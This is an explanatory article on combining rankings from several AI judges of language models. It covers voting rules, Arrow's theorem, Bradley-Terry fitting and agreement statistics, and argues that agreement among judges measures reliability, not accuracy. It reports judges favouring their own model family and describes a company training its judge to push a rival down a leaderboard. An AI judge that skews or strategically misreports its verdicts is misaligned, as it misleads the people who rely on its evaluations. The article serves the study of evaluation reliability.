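# Combining the rankings of several AI judges, and what their agreement shows about quality

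## AI judges, their rankings and the two questions asked of them

An AI judge is a language model used to assess the output of language models. It reads a question and one or more answers, then returns a score, a choice of the better answer, or an order from best to worst. Developers use AI judges to compare versions of a model, researchers use them to score experiments, and organisations that run public leaderboards use them to rank commercial systems. Many of these users now give the same material to a panel of several judges and merge the verdicts into a single consensus ranking.

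Judges can agree because they all picked up on the same quality in the answers or because they share a bias, and the two cases can look alike to someone who sees only the rankings. People who publish a consensus ranking still often report how closely the judges agreed as a reason to trust it.

### What an AI judge does

The usual name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A chatbot's reply to an open-ended request has no answer key, and human ratings are slow and expensive, so the team used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in place of human raters. They tested it on 80 multi-part questions and on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 matched the human preference more than 80 percent of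 the time, about as often as humans matched one another.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of AI judging: pointwise (score one answer), pairwise (pick the better of two) and listwise (order a whole list). Whoever runs the test can also give the judge a correct reference answer to grade against. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it can miss small differences between two answers and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

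All three forms can be converted into preferences between two answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does this by counting the answer with the higher score, or the higher place in the list, as preferred. However, the conversion hides how close the two answers are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of more than 10,000 judgments, judges forced to choose between two answers declared confident winners even when their separate scores for the two were statistically indistinguishable.

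### From single verdicts to a ranking of models

Getting from verdicts on answers to a ranking of models takes one more step. With scores, the simplest method is to average each model's scores over all the questions and sort. With pairwise choices, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a strength *s* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

*s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*).

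A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 three times in four. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable, and the analyst usually reports these strengths on the Elo scale used in chess.

The company Artificial Analysis ranks commercial models this way on GDPval-AA, a set of 220 professional tasks that produce documents, spreadsheets and the like. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a judge sees two submissions randomly labelled A and B and picks one or calls a tie, which counts as half a win for each side. The models' strengths are calculated from all these comparisons together. The final table shows one number per model and leaves out the individual choices.

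### Why one judge was not enough

Zheng and colleagues found early on that a single judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24 percent. They also suspected that judges favour their own answers, because GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the team thought they had too little data to settle the question.

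It is hard to tell whether AI judges favour their own model family, because a family that rates its own answers highly may simply give good answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing different judges on the same family's answers, such as how often Llama judges and judges from other families choose Llama answers. Across 9,312 judgments, all four families tested favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

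*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later panels of AI judges. The team, at the language-model company Cohere, replaced one large judge with three smaller ones from different makers: Cohere's own Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged every answer separately. The team took the majority verdict when answers were marked correct or incorrect, but averaged the scores when answers were rated from one to five, because three judges using a five-point scale often produce no majority.

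The team tested the panel on six datasets. Five held factual questions with reference answers, and the judge only had to decide whether a model's reply contained the reference answer. Human annotators made the same decision, so the team could check the judges' decisions against theirs. For the sixth, a set of hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, the team compared the panel's ranking of nine models with the ranking from human votes.

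On one of the factual sets, made of real search-engine queries, the panel's agreement with the annotators was 0.763 after a correction for chance, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, where 1 is perfect. On the Chatbot Arena prompts, the panel's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with the human ranking, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4. Tau measures agreement between two rankings, and 1 means they are identical. Nine models make 36 pairs, and the panel put 32 of them in the same order as the human ranking while GPT-4 put 30, so the panel's advantage was only two pairs. The panel was seven to eight times cheaper to run than GPT-4.

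Much of GPT-4's poor showing on the search queries was due to its instructions. When the team told it not to overthink the task and made some smaller changes, its figure rose to 0.725. The same instructions lowered GPT-3.5's figure to 0.509 and the panel's to 0.699, which put the panel behind GPT-4. On three of the five factual sets, one of the panel's own members did slightly better alone than the panel did.

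Verga and colleagues expected judges from different model families to have different quirks, so that pooling their scores would reduce the effect of any one judge's favouritism. They found some support for this. On one set of multi-step questions, each judge model received higher marks from itself than from any other judge. On another set, the gap between the panel's scores and the human scores varied less than any single judge's, with a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

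Suppose three judges from different families each add six points to their own family's answers and score all others fairly. Averaging their scores adds two points to each of the three families, so the biases cancel in the ranking among those families, but a model from a fourth family gets no extra points. Mistral's models were in this position in the Cohere study, which ranked them without a Mistral judge on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's membership altered 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families.

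Panels have since become common on public leaderboards. Google DeepMind (2024) chose judges from three companies for its factuality test, FACTS Grounding, to offset any tendency of a judge to favour models from its own family. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a rotating panel for GDPval-AA in June 2026. The word "panel" covers two designs. On GDPval-AA, one judge drawn from a pool of three decides each comparison. On Harvey LAB-AA, the company's legal benchmark, all three judges grade every criterion and the company averages their grades. Both designs limit the influence of any one judge, but agreement on an item can be seen directly only when several judges grade it.

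### Merging the rankings, and asking whether the result is right

Using a panel of AI judges raises the question of how to combine their rankings into one, and the question of whether their agreement is any evidence that the combined ranking is correct. These two questions are easy to confuse.

FACTS Grounding shows the difference well. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, had three judges check whether nine models' answers stuck to a supplied document. They used a public set of prompts and a private one, which made six rankings. Gemini 1.5 Flash came first in three of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash in two, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one, where the judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A count of first places would therefore have put Gemini 1.5 Flash on top. The team averaged the scores instead, and Gemini 2.0 Flash won by 83.6 to 82.9, a gap well inside the margin of error.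 They also merged the six rankings by a Condorcet method, which builds an order from head-to-head majorities, and got the same order as the average. (Between the two leaders there was no majority: each ranked above the other three times.)

So the choice of merging rule can decide who wins, and much theory deals with how to choose one. But no such rule can show that the verdicts it combines are correct. The average and the Condorcet method agreed, but both used the same judgments from the same three models. Jacovi and colleagues had also tested the judges on 402 answers with human labels, and all three erred towards leniency. Even with the best instructions found for each judge, they passed between 32 and 56 percent of the answers that humans had marked inaccurate. Those rates don't show whether the judges passed the *same* bad answers. If they did, every merging rule would pass them too.

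### Random error and shared bias

Whether a panel can correct its judges' errors depends on the kind of error. Random error makes a judge's scores too low on some occasions and too high on others, with no consistent direction. *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured this by putting each question to a judge 50 times, and attributed 44.7 percent of the variation in scores to the judge's inconsistency. It estimated that in a comparison on 100 questions, judging each question once gives about 14 incorrect outcomes, and that taking the majority of 11 repeats reduces this to about five.

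Shared bias is an error that several judges make in the same direction on the same items. Averaging does nothing to it. Write each judge's score as

score = true quality + shared bias + the judge's own random error

and suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, every judge adds a point because the answer is long, and the random error has a standard deviation of 1. One judge will give it about 7, plus or minus 1. The average of 25 judges, if their random errors are independent, will be about 7, plus or minus 0.2. The larger panel has closed in on the wrong number.

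Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) prove the general version in *ROPOLL* for panels that average their scores. If the judges' errors are unbiased and independent, the expected squared error of the average falls at least in proportion to the number of judges. If one judge is biased, the average is off by that bias divided by the number of judges, so if every judge has the same bias, the average has it in full.

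Judges are independent if, once the truth is known, one judge's mistake gives no clue to another's. Panels of judges from different companies were expected to come close to that. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, counted right and wrong verdicts and found that large panels carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

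In an early experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed that models from different companies can make the same mistakes. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each one with a rephrased copy of the list that added no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 21 times out of 23, so both must have been wrong on at least 19 of the same answers. GPT-4 preferred the padded version only twice, but in a majority vote among the three judges, it would have been right but outvoted on at least 17 answers.

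### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is whether repeated or parallel measurements agree, and validity is whether they measure what they are meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the theory to AI judges, connects random error with reliability and systematic error with validity.

AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. If someone sets five clocks by a phone that is ten minutes fast, the clocks will agree, so as a group they are very reliable, but every one of them will be wrong. Comparing the clocks with each other won't reveal the error, but checking them against a radio time signal will. For an AI judge, the equivalent of the time signal is a trusted label, which is a verdict the tester has good reason to take as correct, such as a known answer or a careful human rating. The accuracy of a judge or a panel is how closely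 it matches such labels.

Zheng and colleagues found that showing GPT-4 a few worked examples made its verdicts more consistent when they swapped the order of the answers, but they cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) has since tested this distinction with two kinds of edit, one that should leave a verdict alone and one that should change it. Judges scored 0.945 for keeping the same verdict after the harmless edits and only 0.319 for responding to the meaningful ones.

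### Five judges and three answers

In the example used for both questions, five AI judges have each ranked the same three answers, A, B and C.

| Judges | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | A | B | C |
| Two judges | B | C | A |

Which answer is best?

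## What theory says about combining rankings

Whether A or B comes first depends on the rule for merging the rankings. Most of the theory concerns three rules. Two of these rules put A first when applied to these five rankings, and the third puts B first.

### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

All three rules can use head-to-head counts. A beats both B and C by three judges to two, and B beats C by five to none.

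Borda's rule, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda presented to the Academy of Sciences in 1770, awards points by position. With three answers, a judge's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. A gets 2 points from each of three judges and none from the other two, for a total of 6. B gets 7 and C gets 2, so the order is B, A, C. Sorting by average rank gives the same order, so averaging the positions that several judges gave each model is equivalent to using Borda's rule.

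Young (1994) points out in *Optimal Group Decisions* that an answer's Borda score is also the number of head-to-head votes it wins. B won two votes against A and five against C, for a total of 7 points, and it leads because it beat C so heavily.

Under Copeland's rule, from 1951, an answer gains a point for each rival that it beats by a majority and loses a point for each rival that beats it, whatever the margin. A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −2, so the order is A, B, C. A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every rival head to head. Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but Borda's may not.

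John Kemeny proposed in 1959 to look for the order that lies closest to the judges' own orders. Closeness here means Kendall distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. It is also the number of swaps between neighbours that turn one ranking into the other. From A, B, C to B, C, A the distance is 2, because A has to move past B and then past C. Kemeny's rule adds up the distances from a candidate order to every judge's ranking and picks the order with the smallest total. Three answers have only six possible orders:

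| Candidate order | Distance to each of the three judges (A, B, C) | Distance to each of the two judges (B, C, A) | Total over five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1 | 11 |

Kemeny's rule picks A, B, C. Borda's order comes next, only one pairwise vote behind.

### Adding or removing a model

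Now suppose C is removed. C could not have won, because every judge ranked it below B. But with two answers left, Borda's rule gives A 3 points and B 2, so A moves into first place even though no judge has changed its ranking of A and B.

C made a difference because the two minority judges had placed it between B and A. Each of them gave B two points more than A, four in total, while each of the three majority judges gave A only one point more than B, three in total. Without C, each judge's preference counts for one point and A wins, as the majority prefers.

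Leaderboards are vulnerable to this effect because companies release models in several sizes and versions. C ranks directly below B in all five rankings, as a slightly weaker copy of B would. A developer could therefore lift B to the top of a Borda ranking by also entering such a copy. Adding another copy just below C in every ranking would widen B's lead over A from one point to three.

Condorcet made the same complaint in the 1780s, with an example of 81 voters and three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and beats Jack by 60 to 21, yet Borda's rule ranks Paul first. Peter has 31 first places and 39 second places, while Paul has 39 firsts and 31 seconds, so any scheme that gives more points for first place than for second favours Paul. Condorcet objected that the points mix comparisons between Peter and Paul with comparisons of either of them with Jack.

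Young gives a more extreme example with 100 voters. Borda's rule ranks three serious options b, a, c. Adding three weak options, each of which loses to all three serious ones, reverses that order to c, a, b. Kemeny's rule ranks the serious options a, b, c with or without the weak ones.

Kemeny's rule resists this because of a property that Young calls local independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a group of models is adjacent in the consensus ranking, removing models outside the group does not change the order within it. Weak models that all finish at the bottom therefore can't change the order at the top. The protection is only local, though, and it can fail when the majorities contradict each other.

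### When majorities go round in a circle

The majority preferences of three judges can form a cycle. If one judge ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Whichever answer someone proposes as the best, a majority prefers a different one. The rankings are symmetrical, so they don't favour any answer over another. Borda's rule gives each answer 3 points, Copeland's gives each 0, and under Kemeny's rule three orders tie at a total distance of 4.

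Kemeny's rule can usually settle a cycle when the majorities are unequal. Young takes an example from Condorcet in which 60 voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Kemeny's rule overrides the smallest majority, the 33 to 27 vote for a over b, and returns the order b, c, a. That order agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise votes. The next best order is a, b, c, which agrees with 100.

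If we now remove c, a beats b by 33 to 27 and replaces it in first place. Local independence does not prevent this because c was ranked between them.

Near-duplicates can also change the winner under Kemeny's rule, but in the opposite direction from Borda's. Suppose b's developer enters a slightly weaker copy that every voter ranks directly below b. An order with b at the top must now go against two majorities, for a over b and for a over the copy, each with a margin of 6 votes. The order a, b, copy, c goes against only one, for c over a, with a margin of 10. Kemeny's rule therefore puts a first instead of b. Some other rules avoid this. Ranked pairs, for example, accepts the head-to-head majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It puts b first with or without the copy.

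### What Arrow's theorem forbids

So each of these rules has awkward cases. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no cleverer rule could escape them all. The theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it, concerns five conditions. For a fixed panel of judges and a fixed list of models they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings that the judges could return, including rankings with ties.
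- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every judge ranks model X strictly above model Y, so does the consensus.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no judge whose strict preferences always carry over to the consensus, whatever the other judges return.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the consensus order of X and Y depends only on how each judge orders X and Y. If the judges change their rankings but nobody changes the order of those two, the consensus order of the two stays the same.

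Arrow proved that with three or more models, no rule meets all five conditions.

Simple head-to-head majority voting fails social ordering because its results can form cycles. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny always produce a ranking but fail independence. The running example shows this for Borda. If the two minority judges change their ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C, they still prefer B to A, but A overtakes B by 8 points to 7.

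The theorem means that no rule can be safe on all possible inputs, but many real inputs are harmless. Suppose that several judges care only about how long an answer is. Each has a favourite length, and likes an answer less the further it is from that length in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of such judges, if none of them has ties, can never produce a majority cycle. A panel can therefore produce a consistent majority ranking even when all its members are judging the wrong thing, so the absence of cycles is no evidence that they are judging quality.

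Arrow also assumed that judges supply only rankings. Many AI judges give scores, which can avoid his impossibility result. If an odd number of judges grade every model and the rule sorts models by median grade, the comparison between X and Y depends only on their grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains that this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades.

However, a grade has to mean much the same thing from every judge. If judges can have very different thresholds, their grades carry no more information than their rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies again. This is a concern with AI judges. The three judges in FACTS Grounding differed widely in leniency, so a pass from one did not mean the same as a pass from another.

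### Judges as noisy readers of a true order

Arrow studied preferences, where there may be no right answer and a rule can only be fair or unfair. People who rank models usually think some models really are better than others. If they are right, the judges' rankings are evidence about a true order that nobody can see directly, and a good rule recovers that order as often as possible.

Condorcet treated votes as imperfect evidence about which option is right. Suppose 100 people choose between two options, each is right 60 percent of the time, and they err independently. A 55 to 45 vote is then about 58 times as probable if the majority is right as it is if the minority is right. When an odd number of equally good voters choose between two options, simple majority is the rule most likely to pick the right one.

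When some judges are better than others, the best rule is a weighted majority in which a judge who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Young's example is a committee with two members who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent of the time. Each stronger member's vote should count about 5.4 times as much as a weaker member's. One strong member and two weak ones can then outvote the other strong member and the third weak one, but the three weak members can't outvote a single strong one.

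For three or more models, Young uses a simple model of error. There is a true order, and for every pair of models each judge has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of putting that pair the right way round. The errors are independent across pairs and across judges, an assumption that AI judges may well break. Suppose a candidate order agrees with *S* of the judges' *M* pairwise verdicts. If that order is the true one, the probability of seeing exactly these verdicts is proportional to

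*p*<sup>*S*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*M* − *S*</sup>.

Since *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, this probability grows with every extra agreement. The most likely order is therefore the one that agrees with the most verdicts, which also has the smallest total Kendall distance to the judges' rankings. Kemeny's rule chooses this order. Kemeny presented the rule as a compromise between opinions, and Young showed that it also gives the most likely true order under this model.

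In the running example, the five judges give 15 pairwise verdicts. The order A, B, C agrees with 11 of them and the order B, A, C with 10, so A, B, C is more likely by a factor of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a judge is right on a pair. If *p* is 60 percent, that factor is only 1.5.

The most likely order need not start with the answer that is most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, noted that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the single best option, and this happens in the running example if the judges are poor. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand and judges are right on 55 percent of pairs, A, B, C is still the most likely order, with a probability of 29 percent. But the two orders that start with B have a combined probability of 44 percent, against 40 percent for the two that start with A, so someone who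 wants only the best answer has a better chance with B. If the judges are right on 90 percent of pairs, A is the best answer with a probability of 89 percent, and the most likely order does start with the answer most likely to be best. The better rule therefore depends on whether the user wants a whole ranking or just a winner, and on how accurate the judges are, which their rankings alone may not reveal.

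*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation* (van Elst, Le Caillec and colleagues, 2026) tested the rules against simulated hostile judges. Each trial had 100 rankings of eight items, 30 percent of them scattered around the reverse of the true order. On average, the consensus misordered 0.58 of the 28 pairs of items under Kemeny's rule, 0.59 under Copeland's and 0.91 under Borda's. All three rules did well, but the misleading rankings were a minority, and the other judges were honest and erred independently.

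Combined rankings are much worse when most judges share an error. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rank aggregation methods for the Web* (2001), studied how to merge the results of several search engines so that spam pages would rank at the bottom. Their method works when a page has fooled fewer than half of the engines, but they wrote that if it has fooled most of them, no combination of those engines can defeat the spam. The same is true of answers that fool most of a panel of AI judges, so Kemeny's rule will reproduce the majority's mistake.

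### Choosing a rule by its consistency

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, by Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, proposes a way to choose between rules without knowing the true order. The user splits a large panel at random into two halves, applies each candidate rule to both, and counts the pairs that the two resulting rankings order differently. After many such splits, the user adopts the rule with the least average disagreement. The paper also suggests fixing that rule for future rounds, which makes it harder for anyone to pick a rule later because they like its result.

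Choosing the rule whose rankings agree most between two halves of the panel is a sensible way to reduce arbitrariness, but it measures reliability, not accuracy. If every judge favours long answers, both halves will too, and a rule that preserves that bias will look very consistent. A rule that ignored the judges and always returned the same list would be perfectly consistent, so the user has to exclude such rules from the start.

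### The Bradley–Terry model

Young's error model unrealistically assumes that a judge is as likely to confuse the best AI model with the worst as to confuse two that are nearly equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, an AI model's chance of winning a comparison is instead its share of the pair's combined strength, so a judge is more likely to confuse two models when their strengths are close.

The 15 pairwise verdicts of the running example can serve as data. A won 6 of its contests, B won 7 and C won 2. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so C's strength can be set to 1. The strengths that make the verdicts most probable are then about 3.46 for A and 4.69 for B. B comes first, with an expected win rate against A of

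4.69 / (4.69 + 3.46) = 0.58.

Yet B won only two of its five actual contests with A. A reader who saw only B's lead of about 53 Elo points would not guess that most judges preferred A.

When every pair of models has met equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking always matches Borda's. At the best-fitting strengths, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, and a stronger model has more expected wins. Ranking by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking by wins, which is Borda's order. The Bradley–Terry ranking then also shares Borda's weakness. In the example, if C drops out, the fitted strengths of A and B are in the ratio 3 to 2 and A goes first.

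Counting wins and fitting Bradley–Terry can give different results when some pairs meet more often than others, which happens on most public leaderboards. A plain count of wins then rewards a model for meeting weak opponents, and Bradley–Terry corrects for this. But Bradley–Terry gives each model only one strength, so it can't represent a cycle or a model that does unusually well against one particular rival.

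### The cost of computing Kemeny's order

Borda and Copeland scores are quick to compute, even for thousands of models. The obvious way to apply Kemeny's rule is to try every order, but ten models have 3,628,800 possible orders and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with four rankings to merge. This means that no known method is fast on every large input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

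One shortcut is to minimise Spearman's footrule, the sum of the differences in rank position, instead of the Kendall distance. For complete rankings, a computer can do this quickly, and the resulting order has at most twice the total Kendall distance of Kemeny's. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* also points to methods that come as close to the optimum as the user likes, but they take longer to run as the required precision increases.

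Local Kemenization, another shortcut from Dwork and colleagues, starts from any order, such as Borda's, and swaps two neighbours whenever a majority of judges prefers the lower one. In the running example, it starts from B, A, C. Three of the five judges prefer A to B, so it swaps them and stops at A, B, C. The procedure may stop before reaching the best order, but it brings the Condorcet winner to the top if there is one. In the simulation by van Elst and colleagues, it turned Borda's and Copeland's orders into Kemeny's in almost all cases.

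Computing time is seldom a serious obstacle for AI judges, because a panel usually ranks a few dozen models at most, and standard optimisation software can often find the exact Kemeny order for lists of that size.

### Giving a minority its share

In the running example, Kemeny's order is the one that three of the five judges returned. Whenever more than half of the judges submit the same ranking, Kemeny's rule returns that ranking, and the other judges' rankings have no effect. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings (2024)* argues that this is wrong for many uses. For example, if someone ranks products by quality and price and gives quality a weight of 51 percent, quality should have 51 percent of the influence on the result, but Kemeny's rule gives it all the influence.

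The proposed remedy, which Kemeny had suggested as an alternative, is to square each distance before adding. Squaring gives more weight to large distances from any judge. In the running example, the total for A, B, C is now 2² + 2² = 8, because it is at distance 2 from both minority judges. B, A, C is at distance 1 from all five judges, so its total is only 5. The squared rule therefore picks B, A, C, the same order as Borda's.

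Young had argued against squaring in 1994. In his example, 21 of 41 voters rank three options a, b, c, yet the squared rule puts b first, largely because of 11 voters who rank them c, b, a. Their rankings are far from the majority's, so squaring gives them extra weight. That weight puts b ahead of a, even though neither is these voters' first choice. Young thought this made little sense.

Which view is right depends on what the judges disagree about. If they are all estimating the same quality and some of them are mistaken, there is no reason to give the mistaken ones a share of the result. But if one judge is told to rank models by factual accuracy and another by clarity, the two rankings measure different things, both of which the user wants. A rule that lets the criterion with more weight decide everything then throws away information the user asked for.

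### Judges with a stake in the result

So far, every judge has reported its ranking honestly, even if that ranking was wrong. But a judge that favors a particular outcome might do better by reporting a different ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, one of three judges ranks four models A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. Borda's rule gives 4 points for first place down to 1 for last, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first judge moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins. B would still win a head-to-head vote against A, since two of the three judges prefer it.

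A rule is strategyproof if no judge can ever gain by misreporting its ranking. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Eberl and Lederer, 2026) defines a gain as a consensus with a smaller Kendall distance to the judge's true ranking. Kemeny's rule is strategyproof in this sense for up to three models, given suitable tie-breaking, but not for four. In one of the paper's examples, with five judges, one judge's true ranking is b, c, d, a, which differs from the Kemeny consensus on four of the six pairs. If the judge swaps b and c in its report, the new consensus differs from its true ranking on only three pairs.

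Eberl and Lederer then proved that no reasonable rule can do better in general. They required only that the rule treat all judges alike and put X above Y whenever every judge does. No such rule is strategyproof if there are five or more models and an even number of judges, or four models and a number of judges divisible by four. They translated the smallest cases into logical formulas, one with more than 59 million clauses, and used a computer to show that the formulas cannot be satisfied. They extended the result to larger panels by further argument and checked the whole proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

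The result does not cover every panel. For four models and three or five judges, the same computer search found rules that meet all the conditions. For five or more models and an odd number of judges, the proof requires a stronger condition, that the consensus follows any preference shared by all judges but one.

How much a dishonest judge can gain also varies between rules. A judge that disagrees with the honest consensus on every pair of models can't gain by misreporting its ranking under Kemeny's rule, but sometimes can under Borda's. But Kemeny's rule can still allow large gains in other cases. With ten models there are 45 pairs, and a judge that agrees with the honest consensus on only one of them can sometimes raise that to at least 35 by misreporting.

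An AI judge may favour its own maker's models because it rates its own family's style too highly, as all four families did in the study by Awuni and colleagues. A strategyproof rule would not help if the judge reports that ranking sincerely, because the rule only removes the reward for misreporting and would merge the biased ranking like any other.

The theorem matters when someone shapes a judge's verdicts to influence the combined ranking. A company that supplies a judge for a public leaderboard, and knows the merging rule and roughly how the other judges will vote, could train or instruct its judge to put the company's closest rival near the bottom. The company would probably care only about its own model's place, a narrower aim than the one Eberl and Lederer study. An older result, proved by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s, applies to that aim. It shows that with three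 or more candidates, every rule that picks a single winner without using chance, and under which any candidate could win, is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. A leaderboard's operator therefore can't rely on the merging rule to prevent manipulation, and has to control who chooses the judges and writes their instructions.

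## What agreement statistics measure

Most published figures for how closely judges agree come from one of five statistics, which answer different questions.

| Statistic | What it compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | Two rankings | Do the judges order most pairs of models alike? |
| Spearman's rho | Two rankings | Do the judges put each model in about the same position? |
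| Kendall's W | Three or more rankings | Do the judges as a group put the same models high and the same models low? |
| Cohen's kappa | Two judges' labels | Do the judges give the same label more often than chance would produce? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more judges' labels or scores | How much smaller is the judges' disagreement than chance would produce? |

The true order of the models appears in none of the formulas.

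### Tau and rho

Kendall's tau counts pairs. Let *C* be the number of pairs of models that two judges put in the same order, *D* the number they put in opposite orders, and *n* the number of models. Then

tau = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

In the running example, a majority judge (A, B, C) and a minority judge (B, C, A) agree only that B beats C. They order one pair the same way and two pairs in opposite ways, so their Kendall's tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Without ties, a tau of 0.8 means the judges order 90 percent of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0 means they order half of them the same way.

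Spearman's rho works on positions. If *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, and there are no ties,

rho = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A moves by two places between the two camps, and B and C move by one each. The squares of these moves add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5. Because rho uses squared differences, one model that moves a long way lowers it more than several that move a little.

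Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho both ignore the size of the gaps between models' scores. If one judge scores three models 9, 8 and 7 and another scores them 9, 2 and 1, both statistics equal 1.

### Kendall's W

For a whole panel, add up each model's positions over all *m* judges. If *R<sub>i</sub>* is the total for model *i* and *R̄* is the average total,

W = 12Σ(*R<sub>i</sub>* − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

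These are the same totals that Borda's rule sorts by. In the running example they are 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, with an average of 10. The squared differences from the average add up to 14, and W is 12 × 14 / (25 × 24), or 0.28.

That figure is lower than it looks, because W can't be negative and random rankings produce a W of 1/*m* on average. For five judges this is 0.2. Five random rankings of three models would reach 0.28 or more about 37 percent of the time. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values in language models' answers, warns that a W of 0.51 means one thing with four rankings, where chance gives 0.25, and another with two, where chance gives 0.5. A simple conversion puts panels of different sizes on one scale:

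mean rho over all pairs of judges = (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1).

With four rankings, a W of 0.51 is a mean rho of 0.35. With two it is 0.02.

In the running example, the conversion gives a mean rho of 0.1. Averaging over the pairs of judges gives the same answer, since four of the ten pairs have a rho of 1 and the other six have −0.5. (The mean tau is 0.2.) No pair has a rho near 0.1. The panel is split into two camps, each unanimous, but the average makes it look like five judges who barely agree.

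A significance test on W checks only whether random ranking could explain the judges' agreement. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), several models graded student essays, and their W for coherence was 0.29 (p = 0.009), which is weak agreement even though chance is unlikely to explain it.

At the other extreme, four judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal tasks, had a W of 0.984. That corresponds to a mean rho of 0.98. The paper reports a mean tau of 0.913, which means that two judges ordered about 4 percent of pairs differently on average. *Magis-Bench* takes the high W as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. A W this high rules out haphazard ranking, but a bias shared by all four judges would also raise it.

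### Kappa and alpha

Many judges return labels, such as pass or fail, instead of rankings. The share of answers on which two judges give the same label is their raw agreement, *p<sub>o</sub>*. Cohen's kappa compares this with *p<sub>e</sub>*, the agreement to expect if each judge kept its own pass rate but handed out its passes at random:

kappa = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*).

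Suppose two judges each pass 50 of 100 answers and agree on 90. Expected chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.8. Now suppose each judge passes 95 and they again agree on 90. Expected chance agreement is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, which is higher than the observed 0.90, so kappa drops to about −0.05.

The second result is informative. Each judge rejected five answers, and ten disagreements means that they never rejected the same one, which matters to anyone using these judges to find bad answers. If four of the five rejections had matched, raw agreement would have risen only from 90 to 98 percent, while kappa would have risen to 0.79. However, five rejections per judge is very little evidence. Two judges rejecting five answers each at random would have no rejections in common 77 percent of the time.

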